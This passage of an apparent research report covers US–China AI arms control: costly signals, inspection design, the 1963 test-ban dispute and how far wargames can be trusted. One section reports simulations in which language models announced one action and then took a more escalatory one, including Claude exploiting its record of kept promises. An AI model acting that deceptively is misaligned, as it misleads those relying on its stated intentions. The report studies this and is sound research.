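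14 × p ≥ 20 × (1 − p),

which means that p has to be at least 59%. If China could recover quickly from a trick and would lose only 10, 42% would be enough. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends resilience alongside mutual restraint and assurance. In this example, resilience helps because a country that can survive a mistake doesn't need to be as sure of its rival.

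The other way to get an offer accepted is to raise p. A government can do this with a costly signal, an act it would be unlikely to take if it didn't mean what it said. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive at the start, such as mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands by arranging to face consequences if they don't follow through, usually punishment by people at home.

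Suppose a sincere government would gain 20 from a deal, and an insincere one would gain 8 from its rival's misplaced trust. If making the offer means giving up 5 at the start, both would make it, and the rival learns nothing. If it means giving up 10, only the sincere government would make it. If it means giving up 25, neither would. So the offer shows sincerity only if the government making it has to give up between 8 and 20.

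A sincere government loses less by tying its hands. With a penalty of 10 for backing out, it keeps the full 20, while an insincere government would lose a net 2. But the penalty has to be likely enough to work. If the insincere government thinks it has an even chance of escaping punishment, the penalty has to be more than 16 to deter it.

A signal can make an offer believable even if some insincere governments would send it too. Say China starts out 40% sure that the Americans are sincere. If every sincere government would send the signal and a quarter of insincere ones would too, seeing it raises China's estimate to 73%, and China should accept. If half of the insincere ones would send it, the estimate rises only to 57%, and China should still refuse.

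Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more kinds of cost, called instalment costs and reducible costs. In its experiments, all four kinds could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs could do so when the costs were low. A token gesture of restraint is therefore unlikely to persuade many rivals.

Even a gesture that requires a large sacrifice may not change a bad reputation. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that foreign audiences can nearly always find words or actions that fit what they already suspect. When a government's words and actions conflict, these audiences will mostly believe the actions. A country that is racing hard will struggle to reassure anyone, but Mueller doubts that restraint alone would change impressions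 much.

The rules of an exercise also affect which signals players can send. In Intelligence Rising, teams give up nothing to make a promise in the negotiation phase, so a bluffing team can make one as easily as a sincere team. A public policy action is better evidence because each team has so few of them, but a rival sees it only after committing its own moves for that turn.

### An offer from the side that is behind

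A country that is losing the race gains from slowing everyone down, whether or not it worries about AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) attribute this motive to China in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that China is behind in foundation models and the hardware for running them, and would benefit if others slowed down while it tried to speed up.

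The side that is behind could answer this suspicion by halting a training run before talks begin, because it can't recover the lost weeks. Stopping 100,000 chips for 30 days wastes 72 million chip-hours, or $144 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. The lost time probably matters more, since a month's halt could erase a sixth of a six-month lead, and a follower that halts alone falls further behind.

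How much the halt proves depends on what the government was going to do anyway. A company that has just finished training a model may need the next month to test it, so it gives up little by pausing training. A country short of chips might not have planned a large run. The chips could also be used to run existing models, which in the AI Futures Project's exercise can do AI research. A rival should therefore want to see that the chips are idle and to know how far the run had progressed when it stopped.

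Nuclear testing provides a precedent. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the Soviet Union declared on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same while the three negotiated a treaty. The moratorium became firm only seven months later, after many hurried tests. Although the governments never resolved their doubts about verification, it then held for nearly three years under two American presidents, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

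A halt can last for years without a treaty or inspectors, but announcing one in advance encourages both sides to finish their most important work first. In an AI race, seven months could be long enough to train the system the halt was meant to prevent. A player could instead halt at once for 30 days and promise to continue if the rival does the same. The fixed term limits the loss if the rival doesn't respond, but the rival could still use the 30 days to catch up, so a leader close to superintelligence may consider even a short halt too risky.

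### An offer that would let inspectors spy

Players who offer to open their data centres usually ask the rival to open its own too, and the rival may suspect that this access is what they really want. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem explains much of the history of arms races. Two rivals could save a lot of money by agreeing to limit their weapons, and each could prove it was complying by letting the other inspect its bases. But inspectors looking for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

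An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, and it must not reveal so much that the inspecting government would rather use the information than keep the agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret, and the other can respond with war or an arms race. If future payoffs count the same as present ones, a deal deters cheating when

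[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch it if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is the extra value the deal creates, which is the most the inspecting state could offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheat is if it succeeds than if it is punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left-hand side includes λ because a successful programme becomes visible, which also ends the deal.

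Suppose S is 20, G is 60 and k is 1. Monitors then need to catch at least 44% of unfinished attempts if a secret programme has a 20% chance of success in each period, and at least 79% if the chance is 30%.

Suppose the deal is worth 60 to the inspecting government, while attacking or racing is worth 50 plus whatever advantage its inspectors' discoveries provide. If full access would add 20 × τ, the host can safely allow a detection rate τ of up to 50%. A narrow sensor that reveals half as much about everything else would add only 10 × τ, so the host could safely allow any detection rate.

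| Chance that a secret programme succeeds in one period | Detection needed | Safe limit with full access | Safe limit with a narrow sensor | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 50% | 100% | Yes, with either |
| 30% | 79% | 50% | 100% | Only with the sensor |

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side would see cheating as soon as it began and could respond as it would have without a deal. This suggests that the speed of AI progress alone doesn't make an agreement impossible.

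But the model assumes that a state can make only modest progress in one period, so the other side has time to react. That assumption could fail in an intelligence explosion. The model also treats the budgetary cost of monitoring as negligible, whereas in Gan's model of an AI pause, monitoring burdens both countries so heavily that it can make the agreement fail.

### What inspectors saw, and what hosts feared

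Iraq's dispute with the United States shows how a state can mistake a rival's fear of spying for guilt. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to restart them after sanctions ended. Yet it obstructed inspections, especially of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that ran both weapons concealment and his personal security. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam feared the inspections would help the United States overthrow his regime. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

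Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. An American player could make the same mistake if China refuses an inspection offer, since China may be protecting military secrets stored in the same building. Refusal is some evidence of cheating, but how much depends on what else an inspector would see there.

A country may refuse inspections to hide weakness as well as strength. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have exposed how low its stocks had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A country that is behind in AI may likewise refuse to let the leader count its chips, because a low count could convince the leader that it will win the race easily.

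The powers did agree to limit large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count from outside the shipyard. By analogy, governments should find it easier to agree to limit the building of very large data centres, which satellites can see, than to limit the work done inside them.

Careful design can also reduce the danger. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. American negotiators later came up with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. The Soviet leadership decided that its generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. The result was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles.

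Checking for slow links between groups of chips is similar, because an inspector can see, without reading any code, whether a site can train a large model. Another option is a third party that reports only whether each side is complying. Both governments would have to trust it to report violations and to keep spies out. They have reason to worry about spies, because the CIA penetrated the UN inspections in Iraq.

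A government could answer the suspicion of spying by opening its own sites first and asking for nothing in return until the rival's inspectors have visited. It can't undo this concession, because the inspectors can't forget what they have seen. The offer is less convincing if the host chooses unimportant sites, but a country in the lead may help its rival catch up by opening important ones. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, China starts with a stolen copy of the leading American model, so the Americans initially have somewhat less to lose by letting Chinese inspectors in.

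### Three inspections or seven

In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union nearly agreed on inspections for a nuclear test ban, but they couldn't settle on the number. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect tremors there but couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors each year. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow proposed three visits in 1960, when Washington wanted 20. Moscow withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send "NATO spies".

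A State Department *Editorial Note* quotes a July 1962 report by the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, which describes Khrushchev as obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate Soviet missiles. Thompson thought the more important reason was probably Khrushchev's wish to hide how weak the Soviet Union was.

In December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year and apparently expected the Americans to accept. The Soviets believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told Deputy Foreign Minister Kuznetsov that that many would be enough. The president answered in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963) that there had been a misunderstanding, and that Dean had mentioned only a number between eight and ten.

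*Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963) gives the American version of the conversation. Kuznetsov recalled that Dean had earlier spoken of a "small" number of inspections, and Dean then explained what "small" meant. The Americans had asked for one inspection for every five unexplained tremors, which came to 12 a year by Soviet estimates of the number of tremors and up to 20 by American ones. Better instruments had allowed them to reduce the number to eight or ten. Dean insisted that nobody could have misunderstood this.

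Dean had an obvious interest in denying the mistake, and he was not the only American the Soviets had talked to. According to a State Department *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, a Soviet contact named Zhukov told the magazine editor Norman Cousins that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had also said two or three inspections would be enough. Zhukov said Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy refused. The account is third-hand, but it suggests that one side felt cheated even though the offer and the refusal were both sincere.

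Each government also thought it had made the larger concession. The Americans had come down from 20 inspections to seven by February 1963. Khrushchev had accepted inspections after rejecting them altogether. He told Kennedy that they weren't really necessary and that he was agreeing only to settle the remaining differences.

The difference between three and seven inspections mattered less technically than it seemed. Suppose the Soviets hid one test among 60 unexplained tremors and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 5% chance of finding it, and seven a 12% chance. If the Soviets hid four tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 19% and 40%. Real inspectors would have done better by picking the most suspicious tremors. Dean also wanted more inspections because he thought the Americans would never dare to use their last one of the year. A quota of two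 or three would then leave one or two at most, and he expected arguments over using even those.

The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. Moscow thought the other details would be easy once they agreed on the number of inspections, while Washington and London wanted to know how inspections would work before agreeing on a number. In an April 1963 letter, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, admitted that this had led to an impasse. They suggested a quota covering several years, which inspectors could have used more flexibly.

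Khrushchev withdrew the offer on 15 July. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the negotiations records that the American and British envoys saw no point in arguing and accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Governments could monitor that ban without inspectors, but underground testing continued.

An American player who offers China "limited inspections" of its data centres could cause the same confusion. It would help to state the number of inspections in the first written offer, along with what inspectors may see and who chooses the sites, and to keep advisers from suggesting other figures in private. If the two sides still can't agree, they could settle for the part that each can check from outside, such as a halt to building very large data centres.

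### Whether AGI is too entangled to inspect

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, doubt that inspections of AI could ever meet both requirements. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look almost the same and the technology is used throughout the economy. To tell the uses apart, inspectors would need access to algorithms, training data and deployment plans, which no government would want to show a rival. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant, by contrast, learn little about a country's other military forces.

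The argument builds on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which examines how much civilian uses hinder limits on military technology. The argument is strong against agreements that ban military AI and allow civilian AI, but weaker against a compute cap, because a cap applies to every large training run, whatever its purpose, and inspectors can do much of the checking by counting chips and examining cables.

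Coe and Vaynman mention an older example of the same solution. The interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody would have needed to ask whether a truck factory could build tanks, but the powers would have given up the economic benefits of cars and trucks. A strict compute cap involves a similar choice, and each government gives up more by accepting it as AI becomes more useful.

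Vaynman and Volpe would rather have leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that keeps military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by requiring special hardware or safety protocols for military systems. They think companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets. Such a cartel could make AI weapons easier to limit later. It would do little about superintelligence, the danger that worried players most in the pause games, because a company could build it for civilian purposes.

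They also assume that the leading countries will reach major milestones at nearly the same time and that breakthroughs will be fairly visible. If a company kept its best model private and far ahead of the others, as one did for part of the Optimal China game, rivals would have less time to set up a cartel and more reason to be suspicious of work they couldn't see.

### A promise that its maker expects to break

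Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours AI arms control first of all because "Beijing intends to cheat". They say Americans would obey a treaty because their courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers could ignore it. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They advise denying China chips and other inputs, and developing AI as fast as possible.

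Dodge and Hochberg infer that the Chinese government had already decided to cheat, mostly from China's record on trade agreements and the behaviour of other authoritarian states. If it had, its promises would be worthless. That record is a good reason to insist on strict verification, but it doesn't show what China would do under an agreement that it expected the Americans to verify, or one that protected it from a danger it believed in.

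The German example is more complicated than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. Coe and Vaynman found that British and French officials thought the Allied inspections of Germany worked while they lasted. British officials began to worry about German compliance as the Allies withdrew the inspectors in the 1920s. Dodge and Hochberg blame the later failure on governments that knew about the violations but lacked the will to respond. Better inspections wouldn't have solved that problem, and better chip counts wouldn't solve it today.

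They go further and argue that verifying AI limits is almost impossible, since the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. By their own account, Claude wrote most of the section that makes this argument. The argument has the same weakness as the dead-zone argument, because a cap on training wouldn't require inspectors to know what a model was for. Their stronger points are that chips are smuggled and that Chinese customers rent restricted chips through cloud services, both of which would make it harder to know how much compute China had.

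The rule of law they complained about should also make American promises more believable in Beijing, because courts that enforce a treaty against American companies do what Fearon calls tying the government's hands. China can't easily send that signal and may have to rely on what he calls sunk costs, such as admitting inspectors early. American promises are still weak in one respect, because the next president can openly withdraw from the treaty, as often happened in Intelligence Rising.

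A suspicious government could also divide an agreement into small steps, taking each one only after the rival has completed the previous one. If full cooperation is worth 20 to each side and cheating on the whole agreement at once would gain 30, both would be tempted to cheat. If the agreement is split into ten equal steps, each step is worth 2 to a side that cooperates and 3 to one that cheats and ends the process. A side that cheated at the first step would give up 20 to gain 3.

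A side that cheats at the last step gives up 2 to gain 3, so the method works best when neither side knows which step will be the last, as in the two-player race experiment. It works badly if one step matters much more than the rest, such as handing over the details of a model that could automate AI research. Two governments might open a few data centres and share test results without trouble, yet learn little about what either would do if it were about to win.

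### Who would hold the winner to its word

Promises are hardest to enforce once the AI race is over. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising thought guarantees of each government's autonomy were critical, but a winner could ignore them.

In the earlier example of two teams about to deploy, a team that waited got 20 if its rival won, and needed a guarantee of at least 35 to be no worse off than if both deployed. Suppose the rival promises 40 but might break the promise and leave the waiting team with 20. For waiting to be no worse than both deploying, the team has to be at least 75% sure that the rival will keep its word, which is a lot of confidence to place in a government that nobody could punish.

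In theory, a few things might enforce the promise, but no published account of the exercises describes a test of any of them. Nuclear weapons may be the most substantial. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that AGI is unlikely to give any country a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, or a perfect defence against them. If so, even a country with a huge economic and military lead from AGI couldn't safely invade China or the United States.

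If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed loser could protect its territory without trusting the winner. Countries without nuclear weapons would have no such protection. Fearon also expects AGI to make it easier to undermine a society from within, so even a nuclear-armed loser might lose its political independence. Mueller notes that leaders act on what they believe about AGI. A government convinced that its missiles are about to become useless might attack even if it is wrong.

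Mueller considers whether the United States could reassure China by leaving its own AI infrastructure open to attack. This would work only if China believed it could do enough damage to make the United States behave. It would be hard to arrange, because the United States has so many data centres and private companies own most of them. It would also conflict with protecting the same sites against sabotage. Plan A's exchange of data centres in Canada and Mongolia relies on similar logic, and Forethought doubted that either side would carry out the threat.

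Rewards may last longer than threats if the winner keeps needing something from the loser. Mueller suggests that positive incentives work best when the benefits are continuous and depend on good behaviour. A winner whose AI systems ran partly on chips made in the loser's factories would have a reason to keep its promise, at least until it built factories of its own. This is a reason to settle the guarantee while the rivals are still close and each has something the other wants. Nobody has worked out who would enforce it once one rival no longer needs the other.

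### The talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China held high-level talks that covered AI in the autumn of 2026. A commentary published by Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had urged them to discuss AI safety at that level because the most serious risks cross borders. After a summit in September, Axios reported that the United States had announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

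Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement.

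Neither government has announced a halt to training or invited inspectors, so neither has given up much to show that it is sincere. Public statements by two presidents may constrain them a little, but without an agreed text each government can decide for itself what "guardrails" or "human control" requires, much as Dean and Kuznetsov each had their own idea of a "small" number of inspections.

The talks give neither side access to anything, which avoids the problem of spying but also leaves each side unable to check the other. They fit the advice to begin with small steps. If one country uses the incident channel to report an embarrassing accident that the other wouldn't otherwise have discovered, it will have sent the first signal that involves a real sacrifice.

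## How far the games can be trusted as evidence

Facilitators' and players' accounts can accurately describe what happened in one game and still mislead readers about how often it happens or what a real government would do.

### Three facilitators and their memories

The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, also helped design the game and wrote the paper about it with a fourth researcher. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that people in this position push the story in particular directions. The three are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they shared lessons as they went along. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers.

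They took some precautions. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of that person's own notes. Each facilitator listed recurring patterns alone before the three met to group them. But the notes covered only 17 of the 43 games, and the paper mentions no transcripts. People probably remember dramatic endings better, so they could easily forget a treaty that everyone quietly kept.

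The paper also describes patterns with words like "usually" and "common" instead of counts. Counts would help but would still leave a lot of doubt. If five games had a treaty and somebody cheated in four, the true rate of cheating could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. The facilitators' forms for 17 games included a question about how prominent agreements were, so the researchers could at least publish figures for those games.

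In the Alphabet game, a promise not to hack went missing from the treaty. One game is enough to show that a mistake like this can happen, but it takes many games to find out how common such mistakes are.

The players were also unusual, because the facilitators found groups by word of mouth, mostly among people already interested in AI strategy and risk. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Such people are probably more willing than most officials to agree to restraint. Their acceptance of a pause is therefore little evidence that Washington would accept one, but their refusal is more informative. By this reasoning, one of the stronger findings is that no team delayed its final deployment over imminent safety concerns.

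*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) points out that wargames, unlike real life, give players a strong bias towards action. Someone who has spent four hours building an AI may simply want to see what happens when it is switched on. This bias and the players' backgrounds influence play in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either effect.

The Chinese roles are a particular weakness. Many players were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders or companies than Western ones, and the facilitators add that confident players weren't necessarily accurate. None of the in-person games took place in China. Of the 43 games, 21 were in the UK, seven in the US and eight online, and the others were in Belgium, Sweden, France and Singapore.

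One of the paper's more hopeful findings is that teams playing China took safety at least as seriously as teams playing the United States. But Western players who worry about AI may have given China the policy they want governments to have. Former Chinese officials, or specialists who have spent years studying them, might play the role very differently.

Some of the patterns come from the rules. The designers made companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early, so it is not much of a finding that governments usually fall behind. They also made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, although they later found the faster pace surprisingly accurate. The frequent cheating is harder to interpret, because no rule required it but the defection check may have encouraged it.

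### When the facilitator decides whether inspections work

A facilitator's opinion of inspections can determine whether a treaty survives in the game, because no published rule sets the chance of getting caught for a given number of inspectors, cameras or chip counts.

In the earlier example, a secret project gains a team 10 if nobody finds out and loses it 5 if somebody does. One facilitator might rule that inspectors catch the cheat on a roll of three or more, a 67% chance. Cheating then gains nothing on average. Another facilitator, given the same treaty, might require a five or a six, which lowers the chance of detection to 33% and makes cheating worth 5 on average. The treaty might hold in the first game and collapse in the second, even with the same players.

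Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge small differences between facilitators, for example in how they ruled on nationalising a company or on whether an advanced AI was safe, but don't compare the facilitators' rulings on verification. If all three facilitators doubted that inspections could work, their games would tend to produce broken treaties, which might then look like evidence against inspections.

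The "Reality" facilitator in the AI Futures Project's exercise has similar power. If the players agree to monitor data centres and the facilitator says the equipment will take a year, the deal may fail for that reason alone. A game can show how people react to inspections they believe will work, or to ones they doubt, but it can't show how long the equipment would take, which is a question for engineers.

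### Games that outsiders can't examine

Other exercises have left even less to check. No transcript of the two AI Futures games is available to show what the American and Chinese players offered each other. The Chatham House Rule hides who played each role, though it probably makes participants more candid, especially if they work for governments or AI companies.

The classified 2022 White House exercise had the most realistic players, since they were serving officials. According to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, the exercise considered how an American-Chinese AI race might develop, from trade wars to real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI. If someone in the Situation Room proposed mutual inspections, the other officials' reaction would be better evidence than anything in the public record.

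Sullivan acknowledged that that exercise had not considered that the United States might roll back its own controls on chip exports, according to *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, Briefly's summary of the interview. President Trump later reversed Sullivan's policy of keeping high-end chips from China. Relief from export controls is one of the main things Washington could offer in return for inspections, and it has less to offer once it has relaxed them. Even well-informed officials can fail to anticipate a decision that changes what each side has to trade.

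Nobody in RAND's sessions can answer for China, and the sessions are also divided among different crises. The 52 that Girven counted average fewer than six per scenario, so the six runs that Predd and colleagues describe are about typical. Six groups can show the range of opinions that officials might hold, but they are too few to show whether changing the scenario would make an offer more likely.

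### Games played by language models

Language models can play the same crisis many times, with every move recorded. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used them to simulate nuclear crises between two fictional states. The players were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning.

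Each turn had three stages, and both sides moved at the same time. A model first assessed the situation, including how far it could believe its rival. It then predicted the rival's next move. Finally, it stated an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different.

Payne scored actions on a scale up to 1,000, for all-out nuclear war, and counted a statement as honest if the action taken was within 50 points of the one stated. The table shows how often each model did what it had said by this measure, and how often rivals rated it highly credible.

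| Model | Did what it said | Went further | Held back | Rated highly credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 21% |

The ratings were sensible on average, since rivals trusted the least consistent model least. But Claude kept its word 84% of the time at low levels of escalation and only 27% of the time at middle levels, where it went further than it had announced in 70% of cases. Its rivals failed to adapt to this change, even though they could see its recent record and had a separate memory of major deceptions.

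This supports the earlier worry that small steps may reveal little about how a government would behave when the stakes were much higher. The tournament shows only that these models could exploit a record of kept promises, but people could do the same.

Deadlines also changed behaviour. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when the scenario had no deadline, and won six of eight when it had one. In one of those eight, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which a rule that simulates accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, partly because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it threatened.

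This resembles the problem of the last turn in Intelligence Rising, when a team has nothing left to gain from a good reputation. But the games with deadlines also had different stories from the games without them, and in some, players were told that defeat would destroy their government. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

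The tournament is much weaker evidence about whether a rival would accept an offer of restraint. It simulated a nuclear crisis, not an AI race, and none of the 30 available moves was an inspection or a treaty. The closest were symbolic gestures of restraint and a proposal for a ceasefire. Players also saw a rival's statement only after both had acted, so they couldn't consider an offer before deciding. When GPT-5.2 accurately announced its tactical strikes, for example, Gemini couldn't have used the warning.

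Payne found that no model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The most accommodating move any model chose was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made the models avoid concessions, or that they treated any concession as something that would ruin their reputation.

The scoring may be just as important. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a model that made a concession while its rival attacked would have lost territory. In some scenarios, the player was also warned that it would lose its allies if it backed down.

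Each side's territorial gain was the other's loss, so the players had little to gain together apart from avoiding mutual destruction. In the earlier example of an AI race, a pause was worth more than the two fallbacks combined, so a deal could make both sides better off. Models that refuse concessions in the territorial game might still accept a pause that made both countries safer.

Payne also found that after a model made a nuclear threat or took some other nuclear action, its rival de-escalated only 25% of the time. This is a reason to be cautious about the scenario in which China wins a slowdown by threatening war. But the rules that discouraged concessions would also have discouraged giving in to threats.

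### What happens when the rules change

League and Dawson made a simple change to the rules and got a different result. Their models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis. In the first version, both sides set their own goals and avoided war, but they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides avoided war without demonstrations.

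In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear. They suggest that models may escalate because of the goals a game gives them. The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the texts that models learn from, which contain far more about threats and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's had to choose from a list, so either difference could explain why their first two versions stayed calmer than Payne's games. Still, their third version should worry anyone designing an AI race exercise, because an instruction to "win the race" could make players reject a pause they would otherwise have accepted. Intelligence Rising has winning conditions of this kind,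 whereas players in the AI Futures exercise are supposed to act as their characters realistically would.

Another simulation from 2026 is closer to the subject. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek each play the company that built them, and compete for compute, money and influence over three simulated years. They can send each other short messages, and in early runs a panel of models scored the resulting world as more prosperous when the players used them.

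Even so, the players can't negotiate a verifiable limit on compute. The program automatically limits the share of its compute that each country may use for AI, so the players don't agree to the limit and can't break it. In the runs so far, they were also always truthful about their actions. The designers hope to add verifiable agreements and punishments for breaking them, but for now the simulation shows at most that honest players may benefit from talking.

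It is also unclear how well any model stands in for a person. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was ten, and for GPT-4o it was nine. Simulated discussions between team members were oddly harmonious, and describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

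Those models are now outdated, and their failings may not apply to current ones, but the comparison is still worth repeating. Officials and models should play the same game before anyone treats a model's response to an inspection offer as a guide to what officials would do.

### A better test of an inspection offer

In an ordinary exercise, players decide whether to offer inspections. Groups that offer them may already be more trusting or more worried about AI, so comparing them with other groups can't show what the offer achieved. An experimenter could solve this by writing one offer in advance and choosing at random which groups receive it.

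Lamparth and colleagues randomly assigned teams to scenarios that varied the accuracy of a new AI weapon, the training of its crew, and whether China wanted to escalate or keep the status quo. Only China's posture had a significant effect on the human teams' choices. Every team faced the same second crisis whatever it had done in the first, which made the teams easy to compare but meant that their first decisions had no consequences. A test of restraint offers would need both random assignment and a live rival who can accept, refuse or cheat.

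The experimenter could first test the explanation suggested by the two AI Futures games, that a deal depends on whether the leader fears AI. All groups would get the same crisis, the same American lead and the same number of turns. Half the American players would receive a briefing reporting a 30% risk of catastrophe, and the other half would receive one reporting no risk. In half the groups with each briefing, China would then offer a fixed number of inspections in return for equal access and a cap on training.

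| American briefing | Chinese offer | What the bargaining example predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% risk | None | Some American players propose a deal themselves |
| 30% risk | Inspections and a cap | More deals |
| No risk | None | The race continues |
| No risk | Inspections and a cap | The race continues |

If the offer produced just as many extra deals among Americans who had been told there was no risk, the example would be missing something important. Players might ignore the briefing and rely on their own opinions, so the experimenter should also ask each player privately to estimate the risk before the offer arrives.

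The facilitator's rulings need the same care. Before the game, engineers could write down the monthly chance that inspectors find a hidden cluster of a given size, so that the facilitator only has to roll the dice. When players do something unexpected, two facilitators could rule on it separately, without knowing which version the group was playing. Comparing their rulings would show how much the result depends on who runs the game.

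Further rounds could change one feature of the offer at a time. China might halt a training run before making the offer, or make it on the final turn instead of the second. The experimenter could also raise the chance of detection from 33% to 67% to see whether fewer players cheat. Recordings would show why players doubted an offer, which the existing accounts seldom explain. Participants could agree to release the recordings without names.

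This would take many games. If 20% of groups reached a deal without an offer and 50% with one, a study would need about 39 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. That is 78 games for one comparison, nearly twice as many as the Intelligence Rising facilitators ran in almost four years. Testing all four versions in the table would take 156. If the offer raised the share of deals only from 20% to 30%, one comparison would take almost 600 games.

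Researchers can run hundreds of games with language models, which is hardly practical with people. They could use models to find the versions that seem to make the most difference, then test those few with human players. But they shouldn't treat 600 games by one model as if 600 governments had played, since the model may make the same mistake every time. It would be more useful to run several models and check whether the offer affects them all similarly.

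Former officials and people who know the Chinese government well would improve the human games most, though even they would have much less at stake than a real leader who lets inspectors in.
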